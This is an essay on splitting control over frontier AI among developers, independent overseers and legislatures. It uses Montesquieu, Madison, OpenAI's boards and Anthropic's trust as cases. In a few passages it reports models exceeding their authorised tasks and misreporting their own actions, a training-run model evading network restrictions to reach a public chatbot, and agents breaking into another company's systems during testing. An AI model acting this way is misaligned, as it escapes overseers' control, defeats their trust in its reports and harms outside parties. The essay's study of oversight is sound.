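# Dividing control over frontier AI among developer, independent overseer and legislature

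## What is being divided, and the models of government it borrows from

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They mostly decide for themselves what to train, what to release and when to stop. Some proposals, and a few working arrangements, divide those decisions among the developer, an independent overseer (a person or body outside the developer's management that checks its decisions on safety) and a legislature. They borrow the separation of powers from constitutional government, assigning different kinds of decision to different bodies so that no single body can make them all.

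### The powers in a single release

In June 2026 Anthropic launched two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use. On 12 June, days after the launch, the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), the government said a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was but complied, and both models went offline. Late in the month the department let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the order.

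This episode involved several distinct powers. One is the power to set the standard for how much danger is too much. Anthropic had its own safety policy, while the department applied a test it did not explain, and neither side described the technical changes that satisfied that test. Another is the power to gather evidence, which Amazon apparently did, and a third is the power to judge it, which Anthropic and the department did with opposite results. Anthropic used its power to release the models, and the department used its power to halt them. The power to punish backed the halt, since a company that breaks US export controls risks fines and prosecution.

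The last power is the power to change the rule. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export-control law because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stretched rules on transferring sensitive technology to cover the mere use of a model. The executive branch made this change ten days after an executive order that Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists as its forerunner. The government had not published the directive when the legal site Just Security examined the matter in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), so outsiders could not check the government's reasoning against any text.

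### Who holds the powers by default

The Fable 5 order was an exception, because one company usually exercises nearly all of these powers over its own models, as OpenAI did with its Astra models later that year. OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework, the policy that defines its danger levels, and then rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. This rating means that, with the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the rating, the model's release and stronger protections against misuse together on 3 September.

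Weeks later, however, the company shelved the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests found that it exceeded the tasks it had authority to do and sometimes misreported its own actions. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI set that bar itself. It also set the requirements under which, by its own account, it paused some training for two weeks in the summer and restarted its largest held-back run on 28 August. These decisions are evidence that a developer will sometimes stop itself at a commercial cost, but they are weak evidence of what it would do at a higher cost, and no outside body had to agree to any of them. When OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August, the White House knew of the plan because the company had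 "voluntarily informed" it, an official told Axios (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

A developer can also rewrite its own rules. In February 2026, as Axios noted, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them.

Outsiders most often get a role in gathering evidence. In *AI Governance at the Frontier* (2025), Narayanan, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology sorted several governance proposals by who would do what. OpenAI's 2023 plan left four of its six areas to OpenAI's own teams alone, shared decisions on model development with a joint board that included Microsoft, and brought in outside testers for evaluation. A rival plan from three civil society groups, *Zero Trust AI Governance*, would give independent auditors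 full access to data and interfaces and have Congress prohibit some uses outright.

The table gives the starting position in the absence of any special law or contract.

| Power | Developer | Independent overseer | Legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the standard | Writes its own safety policy | None | Can enact one for all developers |
| Gather evidence | Runs the tests, keeps the records | Tests what the developer shows it | Can call witnesses and demand documents |
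| Judge the evidence | Yes | Can publish an opinion | Can hold hearings |
| Decide on release | Yes | None | None in the single case |
| Halt | Can stop its own training, internal use or release | None | Only by passing a law |
| Punish | Can discipline its own staff | None | Can write penalties for agencies and courts to apply |
| Change the rule | Can amend its policy when it likes | None | Can amend the law |

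A government department doesn't fit neatly into any of these columns, because a body can be independent of one party but not another. In June 2026 the Commerce Department acted as an overseer and was independent of Anthropic, but it answered to the president.

An overseer's ability to halt a training run depends heavily on being able to see what the model is doing. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI reported the incident on 25 September. An overseer with legal authority to stop the run but no access to the monitoring might not have learned of the incident until then, five days after it happened.

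### Why constitutions separate functions

The classic argument for dividing power comes from the French jurist Montesquieu. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), he wrote that experience shows everyone with power is apt to abuse it and to push it as far as it will go. He argued that even virtue "has need of limits", and proposed an arrangement in which "power should be a check to power".

Montesquieu distinguished the powers to make laws, to carry them out and to judge disputes under them, and he gave a reason against combining any two. A body that both makes and executes the laws can write tyrannical ones in order to apply them tyrannically. If the judge is also the legislator, people live under arbitrary control, because the judge can make up the law during the case. If the judge also commands the executive's force, he can behave like an oppressor. The same argument applies to a developer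 that writes a safety standard and then judges its own model by it, since even an honest company may be tempted to fit the standard to the model it wants to ship.

Montesquieu's chapter on the English constitution also separates a power of resolving from a power of rejecting. Resolving means ordaining something by one's own authority or amending what others have ordained, while rejecting means only annulling it, as the tribunes of ancient Rome could. When someone with only the power of rejecting approves something, he is declaring that he will not use his veto. Lutnick's statement that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 was an approval of this sort. Most overseers in the designs that follow would have only a power of rejecting, if they had any binding power at all. They could stop a model but could not order a company to build a safer one.

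Opponents of the proposed US Constitution attacked it for mixing branches of government that Montesquieu, read strictly, would keep wholly apart. James Madison, one of its main drafters, replied in *The Federalist 47* (1788). He agreed that the accumulation of all powers in the same hands is "the very definition of tyranny", but pointed out that in the England Montesquieu admired, the king could veto laws and appointed the judges, and one house of Parliament served as the highest court of appeal. Madison concluded that Montesquieu could only have meant that liberty fails when the same hands hold the *whole* power of two branches, and that the doctrine allowed one branch partial control over another's acts. Madison then went through the American state constitutions and found that none kept the branches absolutely separate, even those that declared the principle in the most unqualified terms.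 He conceded that none had made competent provision for maintaining in practice the separation it set out on paper.

*The Federalist 51*, published a week later, addresses that fault. Madison wanted each branch to have a will of its own, so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others. They should also depend on the other branches as little as possible for their pay, or their independence in everything else would be "merely nominal". Each office-holder also needs the constitutional means and the personal motive to resist encroachment, which is why Madison wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". A senator who enjoys having influence will defend the Senate's powers against a president whether or not she is a good person. Madison thought that no government would be necessary if men were angels, and he relied on self-interest because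 he considered it more dependable than virtue.

Overseers of AI companies need both the means to expose a problem and a motive to do so, but designs often provide only one. An evaluator with deep access to a company has the means, but only a weak motive if their next job will probably be in the same industry. A zealous critic outside the company has a strong motive but lacks the access needed to expose problems.

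Madison allowed exceptions, including one for judges that also suits expert overseers. Because judges need unusual qualifications, he thought the best way to choose them might be whichever finds qualified people, even if another branch makes the choice. He considered this safe because permanent tenure would soon end any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them. He was more doubtful about an absolute veto, whose holder might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. Both worries apply to a power to halt AI models, and the second had already surfaced in June 2026, when OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", as CNA reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos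 AI models*.

Madison distrusted the legislature too. In *The Federalist 48* (1788), he complained that the founders of the American states had watched for an overreaching monarch but forgotten that a legislature can gather all power into its own hands with the same result.

### Three systems of government

Constitutions differ in who appoints the executive and who can dismiss it.

In a presidential system, such as the American one, voters choose a president for a fixed term. The legislature can remove the president only through impeachment and conviction for serious misconduct, not over a disagreement about policy. The president appoints the heads of departments, with the Senate's consent in the United States, and can dismiss them.

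In a parliamentary system, such as the United Kingdom's, the executive comes from the legislature. The monarch formally appoints the prime minister but must choose someone a majority of the House of Commons will support, and that majority can bring the government down with a vote of no confidence.

A semi-presidential system has both a president whom voters elect for a fixed term and a prime minister whom the legislature can dismiss. France is the best-known case. Versions differ in whether the president can also dismiss the prime minister.

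Montesquieu wrote that liberty would end if people drawn from the legislature held the executive power. Parliamentary government comes close to that arrangement, and many stable democracies now use it, which is a reason to treat his rules as arguments rather than laws of nature.

The ordinary company also resembles a parliamentary system more than a presidential one. Holden Karnofsky explains in *Ideal governance (for companies, countries and more)* that shareholders usually elect a board, with one vote per share, and the board appoints a chief executive to run the company day to day. He thinks this structure is a poor fit for a company whose product could change the world, because it gives investors the final say. He also sees problems with the alternatives he considers. A nonprofit board answers to nobody in particular and makes it hard to raise money. Founders who keep a majority of the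 votes are something like dictators. Giving everyone in the world a vote would not work well for a small, little-known company. He adds that the choice gets harder to revisit as more parties acquire a stake in it.

### Why removal matters when nobody uses it

Removal power is the authority to dismiss an office-holder before the term ends. Dismissal may be at will, for any reason or none, or the law may give for-cause protection, which allows it only on listed grounds such as neglect of duty. Either way, most of the effect comes before any dismissal, because office-holders adjust their behavior to what they expect could get them dismissed.

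A simple model makes this visible. Suppose an overseer is considering whether to halt a release. She puts a value *v* on halting it, expects to lose her post with probability *p* if she does, and would suffer a loss *L* from losing it. She halts the release only if

*v* > *p* × *L*.

Let *L* be 10. If her superior can dismiss her at will and she puts *p* at 0.5, she acts only in cases she values above 5. If for-cause protection cuts *p* to 0.1, she acts in every case she values above 1. Under the at-will rule, all the releases between 1 and 5 go ahead without anyone having to dismiss or even threaten her. A record with no dismissals is therefore weak evidence of independence, because a fully independent overseer and a fully obedient one would both produce it.

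The same reasoning applies to arrangements that are not called removal. If a term is short and renewable, whoever controls reappointment can remove the overseer when each term ends. A hostile body that must renew the overseer's budget each year has much the same power. An overseer with a secure career to return to, by contrast, has a smaller *L* and can be braver.

Making the overseer impossible to remove would bring *p* close to zero but create other risks. Madison called a will independent of society "a precarious security", since a power that answers to nobody may side with the oppressor as easily as with the oppressed. The overseer could also be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the body it oversees, and nobody would be able to replace it.

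### Six questions for every design

Six questions follow from this and apply to every case in the sections ahead. The first three are who appoints the overseer, who can remove it and who pays it, and the answers show whether it has a will of its own. The next two are what it can see and whether it can halt work, which establish its means. The last is who can overrule it, which shows where the final decision lies.

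The United Kingdom's Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office and audits central government, is a useful test case. The monarch appoints the officeholder after a vote of the House of Commons. The prime minister proposes the candidate but needs the agreement of the chair of the Commons' Public Accounts Committee, who by convention belongs to the opposition. The term is ten years and cannot be renewed. The officeholder can be removed only at the request of both Houses of Parliament. The salary comes straight from the government's general account without an annual vote, and a commission of members of Parliament, not the Treasury, examines the office's budget.

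The Comptroller and Auditor General has a statutory right to the documents that government departments hold, but may not question the merits of a policy's aims. The Comptroller's power to halt spending is narrow. The Treasury needs the Comptroller's authorisation to draw on the general account, so the Comptroller can refuse money that Parliament has not granted, but cannot stop a lawful programme for being wasteful. No minister can change an audit report, but ministers can reject its recommendations. The usual penalty is uncomfortable questioning of their officials by the Public Accounts Committee.

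## OpenAI: a board that could dismiss the chief executive

In 2023 OpenAI's board could dismiss the chief executive and owed no duty to investors, which gave it more legal power than most overseers have. It dismissed him on 17 November, but by 22 November he had returned and most of the directors responsible had left the board.

### The structure in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a commercial arm that could take investors' money but capped their profits. The nonprofit's board controlled this arm, and its directors owed their legal duty to the mission.

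OpenAI's board differed from those of most startups. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms insist on board seats when they invest and often hold most of the votes, which lets them influence who runs the company. OpenAI's board could dismiss the chief executive, though nobody had elected its members. In November 2023 it had six members, none of whom represented Microsoft, the company's main commercial partner. They were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chair of the board; Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder; and three directors from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

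### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman at a meeting that Brockman did not attend. The one reason in its public statement was that a review had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the board in doing its job. The board also removed Brockman as chair but wanted him to stay on as president. He quit the same day. By Brockman's account, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was the only manager who knew of the dismissal in advance. The board made her interim chief executive.

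On Saturday the press reported that the board, under pressure from investors and employees, was already seeking the return of both men. On Sunday, however, the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, as OpenAI's third chief executive in three days, and Murati returned to her old post.

On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory inside Microsoft. The same day nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees, including Murati, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated the two men and then resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised a job to everyone who wanted to move.

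The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday, and Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs on Wednesday 22 November. Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, chaired the new board. Its other members were Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Neither Altman nor Brockman received a seat at first, though Altman later rejoined the board.

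### Why a valid power failed

The board's opponents reversed the dismissal without going to court, because they did not need to dispute the board's legal authority. The board controlled OpenAI's appointments, contracts and property, but it could not stop employees from resigning. Employees had little to lose by resigning because Microsoft had offered them jobs. Each employee who signed the letter threatening to resign also made staying less attractive to the others, since a company left with 30 employees could not train frontier models.

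The threat put even a director who cared only about safety in a difficult position. If the board held firm, most of the staff would probably continue the same work at Microsoft, whose directors answered to ordinary shareholders. The nonprofit would keep full control of OpenAI, but the company would do little. Giving way at least kept the technology inside a structure with a public mission.

The board also published no evidence, so employees who knew the chief executive could not check the accusation against him. Jonas Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, mentions reports that directors felt Altman had withheld important information and even lied to them, but he advises readers to treat these reports with caution because many details remained private. A board may have legal reasons to say little about a dismissal, but this board's silence left the directors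 with few allies.

No outside body backed the board's decision either. Nobody risked penalties by defying OpenAI's board, whereas Anthropic would have risked them by defying the Commerce Department in June 2026. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits registered in the state, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity, but she did not begin reviewing the company until October 2024.

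### The case against the board

Many people inside OpenAI thought the board deserved to lose. The staff letter accused the directors of having "undermined our mission and company" and of lacking the competence to oversee OpenAI. The signatories also rejected the claim that the company was moving too fast to consider safety. Their complaint about competence is supported by how the directors acted. They warned almost nobody, reportedly wanted to reverse their decision within a day, and chose an interim chief executive who then signed a letter calling for them to resign.

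On this reading, the check worked because the staff stopped an unaccountable board from wrecking the company. Madison's warning about a will independent of society applies to nonprofit directors as well as kings.

The letter is good evidence that the board had not prepared for the reaction, but weaker evidence that the dismissal was wrong, since the signatories could not see the board's evidence either, and their careers and pay depended on the company's growth. It is also unclear what the underlying quarrel was about. One source cited by Fan and Nguyen said that Altman and Brockman favored commercial products, while Sutskever and his allies favored the nonprofit mission. If that is right, the reversal settled a dispute about the company's purpose as well as one about its management.

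### Protecting the people who inform the board

Nicholas Caputo (2024) argues in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that a board with power over the chief executive is not enough. He notes that almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left since the change of directors, and that the company had largely dismantled their teams. He also wants protection for safety staff further down the company.

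Caputo examines OpenAI's safety process as it stood in October 2024. A Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group. The group decided whether to send a case to management and the board, and could recommend safeguards. Management then made the decision, which the board could veto.

The chief executive, however, appointed the group's members and only had to consult the board. Membership rotated every year, so the group had little chance to build experience, and nothing protected members from dismissal. If the testers saw a danger and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The board therefore relied on people chosen by the chief executive for the information it would need to overrule him.

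Caputo models his remedy on independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can dismiss them only for cause, and the bank funds itself with interest on government securities instead of annual grants from Congress. Inside a company, Caputo would have the board ratify appointments to the safety teams and restrict dismissals. He would also give those teams funding that did not depend on the company's growth. Both the dismissal rule and the separate funding would lower *p*, the overseer's risk of losing her post.

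He concedes that protected teams would slow decisions and use resources that could go into beneficial products, and that US courts have been turning against independent agencies for similar reasons. He thinks the case for independence is stronger inside a company, where profit and the public good can conflict, than inside a government whose executive is supposed to serve the public. He still considers outside regulation necessary.

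Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposes to give the board its own source of information: an internal audit team that reports directly to the board and is independent of senior management. Outside directors work part-time and depend on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. Internal audit is the third line in a scheme called the Three Lines Model. The first line builds and sells the products and manages their risks, the second advises and challenges the first, and the third checks whether the other two are doing their jobs. For example, a chief risk officer might tell the board that a model is safe enough to release, and the head of internal audit would tell the board how far to trust that judgment.

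At an AI developer, the auditors Schuett proposes could ask which dangerous capabilities nobody had tested for, and challenge researchers who explained away a worrying result because they wanted to release a model. They could attend meetings and interview staff to see whether the company followed its safety policy or merely completed the paperwork. Employees could bring them concerns they were afraid to raise with a manager. Schuett acknowledges that auditors would add friction, that management could capture them, and that the benefits depend on individual auditors' ability to spot bad practice.

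*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on how such a team might operate, distinguishes audits of a model's behavior, audits of the technical systems around it, and audits of governance, such as who can override a decision to hold back a release. Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they are expensive and go out of date quickly. Governance audits cost less and stay valid longer. The paper favors a mixed team of outside specialists led by an internal head of audit. Timing is a problem because major model releases come about 110 days apart, by the paper's estimate, so a yearly audit would arrive after roughly three of them.

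Internal audit is more relevant to the events of November 2023 than Caputo's plan, because the board's stated complaint was about the information it received. With an auditor's report, the directors might have had documents to show employees and Microsoft, or might have concluded that their suspicions were mistaken. But auditors examine how a company manages risk, and they may have no record of what a chief executive told directors in private. Schuett himself says it is hard to tell what, if anything, internal audit would have changed.

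Caputo's protections would have done less that weekend. They shield safety staff from the chief executive, but the threat to the board came from employees who could leave and a partner ready to hire them. The protections might have mattered more in the following year, when safety researchers were leaving. Both proposals also rely on the board to defend them. A new board could abolish an audit team or dismissal rule its predecessor had created, unless the company's charter or an outside agreement prevented it. Independent agencies are protected by laws that Congress writes, so a president cannot repeal those protections alone.

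### The settlement with Delaware and California

The failed dismissal set off OpenAI's effort to change its structure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The company first planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but dropped that part of the plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is registered, and California, where it is based. In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object to a revised plan, on conditions set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI.

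The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. It keeps this power as long as the Foundation holds a special class of shares, which only the Foundation's board can give up. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to create any other shares that carry a vote on directors. Investors therefore could not vote out the company's directors after a stock market listing unless the Foundation had given them that right.

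On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A contract gives the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board what the memorandum calls "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. The committee can require safeguards and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

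The committee already existed in 2024, when The Decoder reported that it had become an independent board committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and that with the full board it could delay releases. Altman had stepped down from it. D'Angelo, who had stayed on the board after the events of 2023, was a member. Under the new conditions, the committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all board meetings and receives the information directors regularly receive, along with anything else they get about safety.

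The attorneys general provide some of the outside backing that the 2023 board lacked. Under the memorandum, OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or gives up its sole right to appoint directors, and the state can hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense. Company executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the memorandum alone. But these are mostly rights to information, and the memorandum doesn't let the attorney general block a model that the committee has approved.

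The memorandum is also clearer about releases than about earlier stages. It mentions the committee's oversight of "model development", and the approval right may cover development too, but it mentions halting only releases. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing, before any decision on releasing the models being tested.

The larger weakness is that the same people can sit on both boards. The conditions require only two directors, including the committee's chair, to serve on the Foundation's board alone, and they gave OpenAI a year to arrange it. David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY were appointed in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both men joined both boards, and Taylor chairs both, according to *OpenAI integra al colombiano David Vélez, fundador de Nubank, en su junta* (ABC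 Color, 2026). A director with two seats would have to remove himself or his colleagues to use the Foundation's main power. The memorandum's attempted remedy is yearly training on directors' duties, which the company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers provide.

In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), a critic named Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman could count as an attempt, but its outcome supports Weissman's argument. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, called the mission-only rule and the committee's halt power "silver linings".

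### Has the committee halted anything?

No public report shows the committee halting a release. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter declined to say whether it had ever done so, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. He described its power in mild terms, as an ability to "request delays of model releases" until safeguards were in place. Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee shapes decisions before anyone needs a formal halt or approves whatever management brings to it.

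The decisions to hold back models in 2026 do not settle the matter. OpenAI told Axios in August that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and presented this as the company's own choice. On his personal website, Alex Goryachev described a process much like the one Caputo had criticised, in which the Safety Advisory Group assesses the risk and management decides under the board committee's oversight. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September, Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained the decision, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* does not mention the committee.

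The committee did gain a member with a strong motive to use its powers. Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. He had helped develop a standard method of training models on human feedback while at OpenAI, which he left in 2021. He wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) adds that the committee makes the final decision on releases and that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent security incidents.

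Christiano's appointment may also help OpenAI meet the condition on separate directors. If he serves only on the Foundation's board, he and Kolter would be the two separate directors Delaware requires. But California's wording requires the second director to have already been on the nonprofit's board in October 2025.

Delaware has since used a stronger power than notice. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the state's Department of Justice had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. In May, a California jury had rejected a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder, because he brought it too late, leaving less room for private enforcement of the nonprofit's purpose.

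Commercial pressure has meanwhile grown. OpenAI announced in June that it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*), though Altman later ruled out a listing before 2027. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* puts the company's value at about $86 billion in early 2024 and $1.25 trillion in early November 2026. Investors and employees with shares would have far more to lose from another sudden dismissal. The agreements with the attorneys general do not stop staff from leaving or a rival from hiring them.

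### The six answers

The table compares the 2023 board with the committee that now holds the halt power.

| Question | Nonprofit board, November 2023 | Safety and Security Committee since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | The board chose its own members | The Foundation's board, from among its directors |
| Who can remove it? | Formally, the directors themselves; in practice, staff and Microsoft forced most of them out | The Foundation's board |
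| Who pays it? | The nonprofit | The Foundation, with free staff support and services from the company |
| What can it see? | Mostly what management told it | Management's safety briefings; its chair also gets the company board's information |
| Can it halt work? | Yes in law, through its control of the company | It can halt releases; its power over training and internal use is less clear |
| Who can overrule it? | Nobody in law; staff and Microsoft did so in five days | The Foundation's board can change its authority after notifying California; the attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments |

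## Anthropic's trust and the proposed two-board AI company

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent overseer outside the company's board, can choose most of the directors but cannot itself halt a model. Carter (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, considers voluntary arrangements of this kind inadequate and wants Delaware to create a new type of company for AI developers, with one board to manage the company and another to oversee it, as German companies have.

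### How the trust works

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public's interests against stockholders' profits. Its founders did not think this permission was enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* points out that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, which pushes directors to put stockholders' financial interests first. In 2023 the company therefore issued special shares, known as Class T, to a trust run by five people with no financial interest in Anthropic. The shares let the trustees elect and remove some directors.

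Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped to design the trust as outside counsel, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees could elect one of the five directors at first, then two and then three. Anthropic's charter set the last step for 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, if that came sooner. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted time to correct it. According to Kingston, a professor of business ethics, the trust's appointees became a majority on 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic had raised far more than $6 billion by the end of 2024, so the trustees may have been entitled to a majority well before they had one.

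Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have chosen new members in consultation with Anthropic. Trustees serve one-year terms so that their colleagues reassess them often. Because the other trustees decide whether to renew a term, a trustee who angers the company can keep her post if her colleagues support her. The company, and stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, can go to court to enforce the trust's terms.

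Only one of the first five trustees, the chair Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was still serving in October 2026. Paul Christiano left for the US government's AI Safety Institute and has since joined OpenAI's safety committee. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, left over a possible conflict of interest. A critical online post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, called these two the trust's AI safety experts and expressed concern that people without that background would replace them.

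The other trustees in October were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the fifth seat was empty. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust still looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. These trustees are probably well qualified to judge a chief executive's honesty, but they would need more help to judge whether a model's test results were alarming.

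### A conditional majority

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. By then the board had seven seats, and the trust held a single Class T share that elects four of them, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The seven co-founders jointly hold another special share, Class F, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters.

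According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three directors and the other stockholders elect three, which in practice means the founders choose them. The trust also nominates the seventh director, who would be its fourth, but appointing or removing that person requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

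Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust can elect most of its board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the nominating committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. This committee limits the trust's power over the board.

The condition would matter most in a conflict with management. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's offering papers also give the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees who wanted to stop a release would first have to persuade the directors. If that failed, they could replace their three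 direct appointees with people who agreed with them, but three directors chosen by the founders might oppose the new appointees. The seventh director would then decide, and the trustees could not remove that person on their own. The model might already be on sale by the time they had changed the board. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can halt a release itself.

According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees can request any information or resources they reasonably need, though the company can refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The company must also give the trust advance notice of certain major actions. In one reading of an earlier charter, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the trust would get five days' notice before a transfer of shares with at least half of the votes, which is too little time to recruit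 new directors.

### Who can overrule the trustees

Under the original terms, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust against the trustees' wishes. Anthropic called this a "failsafe", and the required majority grew as the trust gained power. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026) gives 75% of the relevant votes as the threshold for one of two alternative routes until November 2025, but this figure comes from a machine-generated summary. The trustees could also agree on changes with the stockholders or, before gaining their board majority, with the board.

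*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown publicly that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The best defence of the failsafe is that the trustees choose their own successors, so without it nobody could correct a trust that had gone badly wrong. Amazon and Google, two of the largest investors, also had no votes to contribute to the stockholder majority needed to use it. In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper that considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but did not think it had resolved the tension between mission and money.

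Since the stock market listing, the founders and employees have been the people best placed to overrule the trustees, and on thezvi's reading of the offering papers they can do so together. Employees other than the founders hold Class E shares, which carry votes on a few special matters. Each employee's votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. In a conflict with the trust, Anthropic's staff would have votes to cast, whereas OpenAI's staff could only threaten to resign in 2023.

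This arrangement protects the trust from outside investors but not from the developer. It could end when the founders leave. If fewer than three of them remain in their voting company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' and employees' special shares disappear, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The trust keeps its share, so it would be strongest after the founders, whose decisions it now oversees, had left.

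### The abandoned pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable, and dropped its earlier pledge to pause. This was close to the kind of decision it had created the trust for. In 2023 the company said it expected the trustees to stay out of ordinary business and concentrate on extreme risks, for example by ensuring that its leaders had reasons to test future models carefully instead of putting a race to market first.

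The trustees had a right to be heard but could not veto changes to the policy. Earlier versions required the board to approve changes in consultation with the trust. The trust's appointees were not yet a majority of the board in February, so they could not have outvoted the other directors.

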